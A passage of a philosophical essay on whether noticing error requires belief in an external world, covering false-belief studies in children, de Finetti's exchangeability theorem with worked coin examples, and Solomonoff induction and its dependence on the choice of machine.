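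Awareness of a contrast may not require the idea of falsehood. *Awareness of Belief* gives the example of Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. One of the two beliefs must be false, but philosophers disagree about whether Tom must be able to understand this. Davidson would say that he must. On the other view, the man with the empty pocket might register that he expected a coin and felt none, and then search elsewhere, without any thought about objective truth. A program could do the same with the forecaster's notebook, since the logarithmic penalty measures how unexpected each day's weather was. Davidson could answer that such a program is only startled, rather than surprised in his sense, but then his argument covers a rich kind of surprise that prediction may not need.

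### What small children and infants can do

Psychologists have tested when children acquire the idea of a false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, told children about a boy, Maxi, who puts chocolate in one cupboard and doesn't see his mother move it to another. They used two versions of the story and asked each time where Maxi would look for the chocolate. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the original cupboard both times, but 57 per cent of children aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

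The version with Sally and Anne comes from a study of autism, *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?*, in which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985) acted the story out with dolls. Of 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 said that Sally would look in the basket, and so did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did. All the children could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so those who failed hadn't lost track of it. They seemed to lack a separate model of Sally's belief about the marble.

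The change around the age of four is well established. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* and found it across many versions of the task. Evidence that infants understand false beliefs is weaker. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* that infants looked longer when a person reached for a toy in a place that didn't fit her false belief. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four experiments by other researchers that tracked where people look in anticipation of what someone will do. Only one gave the original result reliably, and it stopped doing so once they removed confounding features of the design.

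These findings are awkward for Davidson. Three-year-olds talk, and by any ordinary standard they have beliefs and can be surprised, yet most of them fail a test of whether they understand that a belief can be false. Davidson could reply that the test also requires a child to remember a story and resist pointing at the marble, so a child might have the concept and still fail. He also accepts that there are borderline cases of thought.

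Infants can keep track of their own uncertainty much earlier. Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider (2016), in *Infants Ask for Help When They Know They Don't Know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months. Each infant had to remember where an experimenter had hidden a toy and, after a delay, point to the place. Some had learned that they could turn to a parent for help. These infants asked more often when they were likely to get the answer wrong, and they made fewer pointing errors than infants who didn't have this option. An infant could do this by responding to a feeling of hesitation, without understanding that beliefs can be false. So it seems possible to notice that one may be about to make an error without having a concept of error.

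Yudkowsky would expect this. He says animals looked at the sky, were surprised and changed their minds long before there were words. Cats sit on chairs without a concept of sitting, but someone who wants to design a better chair has to think about sitting in general. He thinks the concept of truth is similarly useful for designing better ways of forming beliefs. Undetected errors support his view better than the forecaster's record did, because she could improve using only errors she had already found. The publisher who asks how many misprints two readers missed has to think about the misprints separately from the readers' lists, which requires a concept of error. The misprints may still be part of a model, though.

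### Having to believe in a world

Even if Royce or Davidson is right that nobody can think about error without thinking about a reality, it may not follow that the reality exists. Barry Stroud made this point in *Transcendental Arguments* (1968) about arguments that start from something a sceptic must accept, such as the fact that she thinks or doubts, and work back to what makes it possible. He held that they show at most that we must believe in a world, or that it must look to us as if there is one. To show that the world exists, they also need the principle that a statement is meaningful only if people can find out whether it is true. But anyone who has that principle can use it against the sceptic directly, without the rest of the argument.

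Stroud's point leaves realism unproved, but it doesn't defend shminux's claim. The careful version of that claim is that a person can predict accurately while postulating nothing beyond models of past observations. If noticing a mistake required belief in an external world, the claim would be false even if the belief were mistaken. The stronger reply for shminux is that noticing a mistake doesn't require this belief, and the cases of the infants and the notebook support that reply.

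Davidson also holds that a creature can't have beliefs unless most of them are true. If he could establish this, he would close Stroud's gap. But in *Rational Animals* he argues for it by considering how an observer would identify what the creature believes, and an observer can only count as true what she takes to be true. She may be mistaken, like the onlooker who answered the phone.

### What makes a map about the marble

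Realists say that Sally's belief is false because it doesn't correspond to where the marble is, so they need to explain what correspondence is. It can't be likeness, because, as Yudkowsky points out, Sally's belief is a pattern of activity in three pounds of brain tissue and the marble is a small plastic sphere. He refers instead to the logician Alfred Tarski, for whom "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. A commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* objected that Tarski meant such sentences as a test for definitions of truth, and that supporters of most theories of truth claim to pass it. A definition could pass the test without explaining what makes a sentence true, just as a complete list of Roman emperors would identify every actual emperor without explaining what makes someone an emperor.

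Deflationists about truth think there is nothing more to explain. On their view, "Sally's belief is false" means only that Sally believes the marble is in the basket and that it isn't there. This account does without the word "false" and any theory of correspondence, but it still depends on where the marble is, so a realist can accept it.

Others have tried to explain correspondence through causes. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam inspired the view that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to people's use of it. Fred Dretske explained belief in terms of information, which a brain state carries when it depends in a lawlike way on a state of the world. Yudkowsky's account of light travelling from a shoelace to the visual cortex is similar. Such accounts explain accurate perception better than mistakes. Suppose that on a dark night a raccoon sets off the brain state that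 cats usually set off. If a brain state is about whatever causes it, this one is about both cats and dimly lit raccoons, so the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It resembles Royce's puzzle because the theory ties a thought to its object so firmly that the thought can't be wrong.

One common answer appeals to purpose. The brain state is supposed to respond to cats, just as a heart is supposed to pump blood even when it is failing. Royce later moved in this direction, arguing in *Error and Truth* that error can be defined only through action for an end and some defect in carrying it out. Sally's belief is meant to guide her to her marble but would send her to an empty basket, so it is defective even before she acts on it. This is probably the realist's most promising account of undetected error, but it still has to explain where a belief's purpose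 comes from, and philosophers disagree about that.

The map-only view has a similar but smaller problem. A notebook can pair a person's own forecasts with their outcomes. But the map-only analysis of Sally relied on the onlooker's model of Sally's model, and the view has to explain what makes it a model of her beliefs. Shminux could say that it only has to predict what Sally will do. Suppose, though, that one onlooker thinks Sally believes the marble is in the basket, while another thinks she just has a habit of opening baskets. Both expect her to walk over and lift the cover. If she does, and nobody tests her again, their models have predicted equally well, and shminux has no grounds for saying that either onlooker is wrong about her.

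## A coin whose true bias is never mentioned

Sally can check where her marble is by lifting a cover, but nobody can see a coin's chance of heads by looking at it. Statisticians usually treat tosses as a way to learn about that chance. They call it θ, assume it has a fixed value between 0 and 1, and spread their belief over the possible values before the first toss. Each head then shifts belief towards higher values, and each tail towards lower ones. They seem to have posited a part of the territory that stays hidden however often they toss the coin.

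The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought an agent could reason about a coin without positing a true bias. He held that every probability is somebody's degree of expectation, and summed this up in the slogan "probability does not exist". According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti rejected the idea that these expectations are guesses about objective probabilities, and named Mach among his influences. Suppes, in *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought*, quotes a 1937 remark by de Finetti that shminux would probably accept: "We only apply the notion of probability in order to make likely predictions."

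De Finetti thought some people's probabilities were better than others'. Gillies (2000) recounts in *The subjective theory* that de Finetti used to have his students give odds on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

### Beliefs that ignore the order of the tosses

De Finetti started from a judgement about the tosses themselves rather than from an unknown chance. A person judges the tosses exchangeable if she gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails, so for her HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable.

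With exchangeable beliefs, she can learn from how many heads there have been, though not from when they came. If she also thought the tosses were independent, with a probability of 1/2 each, she could never learn anything from the coin, and even a hundred heads in a row would leave her forecast for the next toss at 1/2.

De Finetti's representation theorem connects these beliefs with θ. If a person has exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of tosses, there is exactly one prior μ, an assignment of weights to the values of θ, for which her probability of any particular run of h heads and t tails is

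P = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ μ(dθ).

The expression θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ is the probability of that run if the tosses are independent and each has a chance θ of landing heads. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by μ. She therefore predicts exactly as if somebody had drawn a chance of heads from μ and then tossed a coin with that chance, even though her beliefs are only about heads and tails.

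*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) sketches a proof that shows where θ comes from. Suppose there will be a million tosses, and 700,000 of them will land heads. The statistician thinks every order is equally likely, so she treats the first ten tosses like ten balls drawn at random, without replacement, from an urn of 700,000 white balls and 300,000 black ones. Removing ten balls from a million hardly changes the proportions, so the draws are almost independent, each with a chance of white close to 0.7. Since she doesn't know how many heads there will be, she averages over the possible totals, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the draws become exactly independent given the proportion of heads, and her beliefs about that proportion become μ. On this reading, the statistician's uncertainty about a hidden chance is uncertainty about how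 often the coin will land heads.

### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose the statistician starts with a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every value of θ, and then sees seven heads and three tails. Her probability for the particular run she saw was

∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1320.

Her probability for the same run followed by another head was 8! × 3! / 12! = 1/1980. Dividing this by 1/1320 gives 8/12, her probability of heads on the next toss.

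A follower of de Finetti can get this number without θ. Before the tosses begin, she judges them exchangeable, meaning that all orders with the same number of heads are equally likely. She also thinks every total number of heads is equally likely, however many tosses there are. Ten tosses have 11 possible totals, from 0 to 10, so she gives seven heads a probability of 1/11. Seven heads can come in 120 orders, so the run she saw had a probability of 1/(11 × 120) = 1/1320. Eleven tosses have 12 possible totals, and eight heads can come in 165 orders, so the same run followed by another head had a probability of 1/(12 × 165) = 1/1980. Dividing 1/1980 by 1/1320 gives 8/12, her probability that the next toss is heads.

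Exchangeability alone doesn't lead to 8/12. Someone more confident that the coin is close to fair might reason as if she had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and her forecast would be 57/110, or about 0.52. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses an odd consequence of the uniform prior. The prior gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so an endless run of heads has a probability of zero. After a thousand heads, someone using this prior would give the next head a probability of 1001/1002 and still be certain that a tail will come some day. To allow for a two-headed coin, the statistician must put some weight on θ = 1 exactly, and de Finetti's follower must give some probability to never seeing a tail.

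### A mixture with no true hypothesis in it

Mathematicians call a weighted average of this kind a mixture. Suppose a simpler mixture contains only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.8 and that it is 0.3, with equal starting weights. After the seven heads and three tails, the statistician multiplies each weight by the probability of that run under its hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The new weights are about 0.96 and 0.04, so she gives heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.78.

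She may take 0.96 as the probability that the coin's true chance of heads is 0.8. But the arithmetic would be the same if that chance were 0.6, or if no true chance existed. Someone else can treat the weights as a record of how well the two formulas have predicted so far, and can work this out from the tosses alone. Any mixture allows this reading, including Solomonoff's universal prior, which mixes hypotheses about strings of symbols.

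A mixture still needs a hypothesis that predicts well. If the coin went on to land heads half the time, nearly all the weight would move to 0.3, because 0.8 would predict even worse. Her forecasts would then stay too low however many times she tossed the coin.

### When there are only two draws

The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The draws are exchangeable because black then white and white then black each have probability 1/2, but drawing two balls of the same color is impossible.

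No mixture of independent draws can match this. If θ is the chance of black, the probability of two blacks under a mixture is the average of θ², which is zero only if all the weight is on θ = 0. The probability of two whites is the average of (1 − θ)², which is zero only if all the weight is on θ = 1. The two probabilities therefore can't both be zero. Since θ² + (1 − θ)² is never less than 1/2, every mixture gives at least an even chance of drawing two balls of the same colour.

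In a mixture, drawing a black ball can never make the next ball less likely to be black, but in this urn it makes a second black impossible. These beliefs also can't extend to a third draw. Exchangeability would give every pair of draws zero probability of matching, but with only two colours, at least two of the three balls must match.

The theorem holds approximately for long finite sequences. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that the probabilities for the first k of n exchangeable observations lie within 2ck/n of some mixture of independent draws, where c is the number of possible outcomes. A coin has two outcomes, so the bound is 4k/n, which is 0.04 for the first 10 of 1,000 tosses. The probability of any event involving those ten tosses therefore differs by at most 0.04 from its probability under the mixture. For the urn with two balls, the bound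 is 4, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, explain that such results are closely connected with the difference between drawing with and without replacement.

These limits do little to weaken de Finetti's position. A person with exchangeable beliefs about the two balls can still predict the draws. She gives each colour probability 1/2 on the first draw and is then certain of the second, but she can't redescribe her beliefs as uncertainty about a fixed chance. For any finite sequence, an exact version of the theorem uses draws without replacement from an urn of uncertain contents. The unknown quantity is then the total number of heads, which people could count. The original theorem doesn't require anyone to toss a coin forever, either. In Schwarz's version, it is enough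 that a person's beliefs put no upper limit on how many tosses there might be.

### Why the order should not matter

A realist will ask why anyone should judge the tosses exchangeable. The obvious reason is that someone is tossing the same coin in the same way each time, which is a claim about a stable thing in the world. Gillies gives the example of a die that careful tests have shown to be perfectly balanced and that has landed about equally often on each face. The probability of 1/6 for rolling a five hardly looks like a matter of opinion. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti at about the same time, allowed objective probabilities in such cases, but de Finetti did not.

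A subjectivist, who treats all probabilities as degrees of belief, can answer that exchangeability describes what she knows. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that de Finetti meant exchangeability to express a person's information, not a physical property of the sequence. The subjectivist knows nothing that distinguishes the third toss from the seventh. If she learned how hard someone had flicked the coin each time, she would stop treating the tosses alike, though the coin would be the same.

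She can also point to Pólya's urn, which starts with one white ball and one black one. After each draw, someone returns the ball along with another of the same colour. After seven white draws and three black ones, 8 of the 12 balls are white, so the probability that the next ball is white is again 8/12. The draws are exchangeable and fit a uniform prior exactly, yet the urn's contents keep changing and nobody fixed a chance of white at the start. The rule for adding balls does stay the same, and a realist can fairly ask how she would know that the draws were exchangeable without knowing that rule. But the rule is not the fixed chance that the statistician had in mind.

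A judgement of exchangeability can be a bad one. In the town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who treats the days as exchangeable and starts with a uniform prior will still give rain a 50 per cent chance after a hundred days. She would do better to treat days as exchangeable only if they follow the same kind of weather. After a hundred days of alternation ending in a dry one, she would have seen 49 dry days followed by rain and none followed by a dry day, so the same method would give rain a probability of 50/51. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti never made exchangeability a requirement of rationality, and he studied weaker, partial forms of it for cases where only some observations are alike.

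The realist can now ask how to choose among these symmetries. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that a rational person would start with any of them. After twenty tosses that alternate HTHT throughout, he expects heads next, but not after a jumbled sequence of ten heads and ten tails. Exchangeability would require the same forecast in both cases. He suggests dividing belief between a list of simple patterns and a chance process. If none of the patterns fits, the remaining belief can still be a mixture of independent tosses. The subjectivist can divide her belief this way without positing a chance, and a forecaster who did so would notice the alternating rain.

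Schwarz also suggests that limited memory makes some symmetry almost unavoidable. Fifty tosses have more than a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible outcomes, too many for anyone to store a separate probability for each. A person with suitable exchangeable beliefs needs to store only two numbers and add one to the right number after each toss. This explains why people might have such beliefs, but not why the beliefs would predict well. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* credits de Finetti's theorem with solving David Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past. That seems too generous, because someone who judges past and future tosses exchangeable has already assumed that they are alike in the relevant way.

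The realist also makes an unexplained assumption. Schwarz imagines God setting a dial for the coin's chance of heads and then choosing how every toss will land. Any sequence of tosses is compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1, so it is unclear why the tosses should reveal the setting. The statistician avoids this problem by adopting the rule that anyone who knows the chance is θ should expect heads with probability θ. De Finetti needs no such rule, because the connection between θ and the tosses follows from the exchangeable beliefs that define θ.

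### Whether the coin has a chance

On de Finetti's view, chances do not exist, so a person cannot be wrong about them. This is hard to accept in physics, where people say that an isotope has a half-life and that they might have measured it badly. Schwarz therefore extends a person's beliefs to cover pairs of a course of events and a chance. The person's probabilities for these pairs follow from her beliefs about events, but she can now say that the chance may differ from her estimate, and that it would have been the same if she had thought otherwise. The onlooker could doubt her own opinion about Sally's marble in the same way.

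Schwarz admits that a worry remains. Suppose two scientists see the same data, and one believes that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds while the other, who had very strange starting beliefs, thinks it is 42 years. Most people would call the second scientist objectively wrong. Schwarz answers that those starting beliefs are irrational, by a standard that doesn't depend on either scientist's opinion. But this standard concerns how to reason, so it needn't involve a chance inside the atom.

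*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) uses de Finetti's theorem to argue that people can keep all the useful reasoning about chances without believing that chances exist. A commenter, TAG, objected that something can be in both the map and the territory. Herrmann agreed that the theorem doesn't rule chances out, and added that some versions of quantum mechanics treat chance as fundamental. Whether such a version is correct is a question for physics, and de Finetti's equation gives the same forecasts either way.

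The theorem also allows someone to deny that the coin has a chance of heads while believing that it is a metal disc with a certain weight and shape. Shminux would want to treat the disc as a model too, but de Finetti's argument replaces only the chance, and it assumes that there are tosses to have beliefs about.

Suppose somebody melts the coin after the tenth toss. The statistician still thinks there is a fact about whether its chance of heads was 0.7, while de Finetti's follower thinks there are only her expectations about tosses that will now never happen. Both gave heads a probability of 8/12 on the eleventh toss, and they would have agreed on the probability for every later toss.

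## Solomonoff's predictor reading a string of bits

A coin's first four tosses come out 0101, where 0 is tails and 1 is heads. A statistician with exchangeable beliefs and a uniform prior gives the next toss an even chance of landing heads. Solomonoff's predictor takes the order of the tosses into account, because it counts only programs whose output begins with 0101.

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff treated induction as extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols, and held that almost every induction problem can be put in this form. The weather forecaster's week was already such a sequence, 11001, with 1 for rain. A photograph or a page of text becomes one when someone encodes it in bits.

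### How the machine reads and writes

A program is a list of instructions, which a computer stores as a string of bits. The machine in Solomonoff's method reads such a string one bit at a time, from left to right, and can't go back. It has a scratch tape for intermediate work and prints 0s and 1s on an output tape. It can't erase what it has printed, so its output can only get longer.

The machine is also universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine of this kind. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) define this to mean that for every machine T there is a prefix q such that the universal machine, fed q and then any program p, prints exactly what T would print if fed p alone. A laptop does much the same when it loads an emulator for an old games console and then runs one of the console's games.

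Any string of bits counts as a program for this machine, although most strings print nothing of interest. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to supply the machine with an endless stream of random bits. The probability that the first five bits match a particular five-bit program is 1/32, and each extra bit in a program halves its chance of turning up. The universal prior, M(x), is the probability that the output of this randomly fed machine begins with the string x. Written as a sum, it is

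M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and the sum runs over all minimal programs whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if the machine has to read its last bit before it finishes printing x. Without this condition, the sum would count a five-bit program again in every longer string that starts with it. Minimal programs for the same x never begin with one another, so even infinitely many of them have weights that add up to at most 1.

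The forecast is a ratio. If xb stands for x followed by the symbol b, the probability that b comes next is M(xb)/M(x).

### Three programs that print 0101

Suppose for the moment that only three programs print 0101.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then zeros forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then ones forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 |

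The weights add up to 18/512. The two programs that print a 0 next together have 17/512, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 17/18, or about 0.94. Counting coin tosses gives the same answer. Nine tosses can come out in 512 ways. Sixteen of these begin with the five-bit program, and each of the other two programs matches one. The machine prints a 0 next in 17 of those 18 cases.

Short programs get more weight without any added preference for simplicity. All nine-bit inputs are equally probable, and a short program gets more weight only because more of them begin with it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, find this surprising. They start from Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, give all inputs equal weight, and arrive at something like Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. They take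 this as a fundamental justification of the razor. That claim is too strong, because the weights are equal only over inputs to one chosen machine, and a different machine makes different explanations short.

The predictor learns by dropping programs. If the next symbol is 0, it drops "print 0101, then ones", and the two remaining programs together give a probability of 16/17 that the symbol after that is 1. If the next symbol is 1, it drops the other two programs instead, receives a logarithmic penalty of log₂ 18 (about 4.2 bits), and assigns probability 1 to every later symbol being 1.

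A real universal machine has infinitely many programs that print 0101, and a predictor that uses one never reaches certainty like this. One program repeats 01011 forever, and another alternates for a million symbols before doing something else. Some programs begin with an instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output. If that instruction takes four bits, any string of n symbols has a program of n + 4 bits, so M gives every finite string some weight.

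People can always make up a hypothesis to fit the data. A program can list a thousand irregular bits, but it is more than a thousand bits long, so it has hardly any weight. Rathmanner and Hutter compare this with the epicycles that Greek astronomers added to their model to keep the Earth at the centre. They also note that a new hypothesis doesn't have to be added to the sum, because its program was there from the start.

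The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent decades on a logic of induction, thought no machine could turn observations into new theories, since that takes ingenuity. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that he did believe a machine could often calculate how well observations supported a given hypothesis. Solomonoff's method doesn't need this ingenuity because it includes every program in advance, but as a result nobody can complete the sum over them.

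### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print 0101 and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they run forever without printing another bit. Suppose the toy case has a fourth program of this kind, seven bits long. Its weight is 4/512, which raises M(0101) to 22/512. M(01010) and M(01011) stay at 17/512 and 1/512. The forecasts are now 17/22 for a 0 and 1/22 for a 1, which leaves 4/22 for no further bit.

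An assignment of probabilities to all finite strings is a measure if the probabilities of each string's two one-bit continuations add up to the probability of the string. If they may add up to less, the assignment is a semimeasure. M is only a semimeasure.

The shortfall can cost money. Suppose a woman treats 17/22 and 1/22 as fair prices for bets that pay £1, and sells a bet on 0 and a bet on 1 for about 82p in total. If another symbol is sure to come, she must pay out £1 whichever it is. One remedy is to rescale the forecasts to add up to 1, which brings back 17/18 and 1/18. Another is to read the missing 4/22 as the probability that the data end there.

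### The same predictor as a mixture

The second form of the universal prior looks like the mixtures of hypotheses about a coin:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

Each ν assigns probabilities to strings, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. The sum runs over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some program, given any string x, can print fractions that converge to ν(x) from below, even if there is no way to tell how close they are at any point. The class includes a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the rule that it rains every other day, and all other distributions that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy.

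Suppose the mixture contained only two members, "alternate forever" with K = 5 and a fair coin with K = 4. The first gives 0101 a probability of 1, so it contributes 1/32. The coin gives 0101 a probability of 1/16, so it contributes 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256. All of the first contribution and half of the second go to 0 as the next symbol, so the forecast for 0 is again 17/18. The forecast is the same because the coin replaces two nine-bit programs that also had a combined weight of 1/256, split evenly between 0 and 1.

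This exchange works in general because chance can enter through the input. A machine that copies random bits to its output behaves like a fair coin. One that reads two random bits at a time and prints 0 only if both are 0 behaves like a biased coin, printing 1 with probability 3/4. Sunehag and Hutter report that machines given random input yield exactly the lower-semicomputable semimeasures.

Rathmanner and Hutter state the resulting theorem, that M and ξ agree up to constant factors. This means that, for every string x, M(x) lies between two fixed positive multiples of ξ(x). They then ignore the constants. Ignoring them makes little difference over a long string, but after only four symbols even a factor of two can noticeably change a forecast.

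M uses only programs that follow fixed rules, while ξ also includes chance processes, but the two forms differ by at most a constant factor. Someone who uses this method can therefore leave open whether the symbols come from chance or from a rule, just as de Finetti's follower left open whether the coin had a chance of heads.

### The dominance inequality

No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. This gives ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x). Because M and ξ agree up to constant factors, it follows that

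M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

for every lower-semicomputable semimeasure ν and every string x. The constant c is positive and depends on the machine, but not on ν or x. Mathematicians say that M dominates every ν in the class.

Sunehag and Hutter derive a similar inequality directly from the machine. Suppose T is a machine that, given random bits, prints x with probability ν(x), and q is the prefix that makes the universal machine simulate T. The probability that random input begins with q is 2^(−ℓ(q)). When it does, the universal machine prints x with probability ν(x), so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) × ν(x).

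In the toy case, the alternating program keeps M at or above 1/32 however long the alternation lasts, whereas a fair coin gives the first hundred symbols a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The product of the predictor's probabilities for the symbols that actually came can't fall below 1/32, so at most five of those probabilities can be 1/2 or less, even in an endless sequence.

The theorems about how well M predicts start from this inequality, but the inequality itself doesn't assume a true source. It holds for any ν in the class and any string x, even if ν gives x a tiny probability and had nothing to do with producing it.

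### Why nobody can calculate M

Calculating M(0101) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print 0101. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general method can determine whether one that has printed nothing so far ever will. This is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

A computer can approach M(x) from below. At step N, it runs every program of up to N bits for N steps and adds up the weights of the minimal ones that have printed x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can know how much is still missing.

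Suppose the computer has found only the three programs in the table, and its forecast for a next 0 is 17/18. A million steps later, a three-bit program prints 01011. Its weight is 1/8, or 64/512, so the total rises to 82/512 and the forecast for 0 falls to 17/82, or about 0.21. The forecasts are harder to approximate than M because each is a ratio of two numbers that both rise, so it may move either way.

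No program can calculate M. If one could, a second program could use it to write a string, adding at each step whichever symbol had the lower probability under M. Each new symbol would at least halve the string's weight, so after n symbols M would be at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the second program has a fixed length, so by the dominance inequality the string's weight can never fall below some fixed positive number. These two bounds contradict each other once n is large enough.

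Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind against Carnap's inductive logic. It shows that every computable predictor has a computable string on which it never does better than guessing. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because it isn't computable. But according to Sterkenburg, people generally take the construction to show that a universal prediction method is impossible.

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* that people understand a problem better once they can write code that would solve it with unlimited computing power. He compares Solomonoff's method with Claude Shannon's work on chess. A commenter, gjm, thought the comparison was too favorable to Solomonoff's method. Shannon's method for perfect play needed an absurd but finite amount of computing, and a shortened version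 could play decently on the machines of his time. gjm argued that a shortened version of Solomonoff's method that was still useful would be too slow even for a computer made from the whole observable universe.

Another commenter offered the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as a counterexample. Users can enter the first few terms of a sequence to find known sequences that contain them, which is useful even though the catalogue covers only a tiny part of what programs can print. Solomonoff was more confident, writing in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

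### Which machine?

The five-bit and nine-bit program lengths in the toy case depend on the choice of universal machine. On another machine, "print 0101, then ones" might take five bits and "alternate forever" nine. The predictor would then give a next 0 a probability of 2/18 instead of 17/18, and the definition of M gives no reason to prefer the first machine.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the problem with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One binary code uses its first digit to separate fruit from vegetables and a second digit to separate apples from oranges. A person who treats each digit as a fair coin toss gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has a separate letter for each item, she gives each of them 1/3. She treats the symbols as equally likely in both cases, so the difference in her probabilities comes from the code.

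Universal machines can simulate one another, which limits how much their weights can differ. If a 20-bit prefix lets either machine simulate the other, the two values of M(x) differ by a factor of at most 2²⁰, or about a million. That factor is very small when spread over a million symbols, but after only four symbols it allows almost any forecast.

Rathmanner and Hutter think the choice of machine matters little in practice as long as the machine is natural. They call the resulting prior "completely objective", which is hard to reconcile with their listing the choice of machine among the field's outstanding problems. Solomonoff (2009) accepted that this choice makes the method subjective and considered this desirable, because it lets people put what they already know into the predictor.

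One of Yudkowsky's commenters, Ian Televan, asked why dependence on the machine doesn't make the method circular. The only solution he saw was to choose a machine that gives short programs to the strings that are common in our universe, or that we care about. A realist could say that such a machine already contains knowledge of the world, while Shminux would say it contains a summary of past observations. Either way, some of the forecasts' accuracy would come from the choice of machine rather than from the formula.

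Defenders of Solomonoff induction have a standard answer to the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of machine, which is that the predictions converge. Since each machine's prior dominates the other's, someone who uses either prior can be practically certain, by her own probabilities, that their predictions will eventually agree. This form of the claim doesn't assume that the bits have a true source. Defenders answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by pointing to approximations that a computer can run.

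In 2022 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders can't use both answers at once. A usable approximation has to be a computable probability measure, and by Putnam's construction every such measure assigns probability zero to some infinite computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they aren't guaranteed to converge. They may even, with positive probability, move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. Defenders can therefore either keep M, which nobody can calculate, or use an approximation whose dependence on the machine may never disappear.

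Defenders might require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. That would restore agreement, but only by assuming in advance that certain computable patterns will never occur, which is the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid. They might instead say that their real probabilities are those of M, and that they use approximations only to calculate and report them. Neth doubts that this is possible, because any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

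His dilemma applies to both realists and map-only thinkers. It is most awkward for anyone who hoped Solomonoff's formula would determine which maps an agent begins with, because in practice the agent still has to choose them.

### Looking for a world in the definition

The first definition of M uses a machine, which is a rule for turning input strings into output strings, and programs, which are themselves strings and are weighted only by length. The second definition adds semimeasures, which assign numbers to strings. Neither definition has a term for whatever produced x, so the string 0101 gets the same weight whether it records coin flips, the weather or someone's typing.

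The abstract of Solomonoff's 1964 paper introduces the method in similarly spare terms, without mentioning an environment. It describes a sequence of symbols that presumably contains all the information the induction will use, and a way to get probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a machine.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) describes Solomonoff's method as an optimal way to predict future data if the data come from a computable probability distribution, which he calls the true environmental distribution, μ. He then extends the method to AIXI, an idealised agent that acts as well as predicts. In the simplest version of this setting, the environment is a second machine that reads the agent's actions and writes what the agent perceives. It has a work tape that the agent can't read, which Hutter says holds the environment's "secrets".

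Hutter's description of the agent's situation includes a second machine with a tape the agent can never read. That tape is about as close to an external world as this mathematics comes, but the formula for M doesn't contain a second machine. Even for the agent, Hutter lets μ describe either an environment that behaves randomly or someone's incomplete information about an environment that doesn't.

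Rathmanner and Hutter derive M by assuming that a deterministic, computable process governs the world. They call the program for this process the true environment and ask how probable it is that such a program prints x. The final sum covers every program that prints x, and nothing marks one of them as the true one. They then explain the same formula using random noise fed into a machine, an explanation that requires no assumption about the world.

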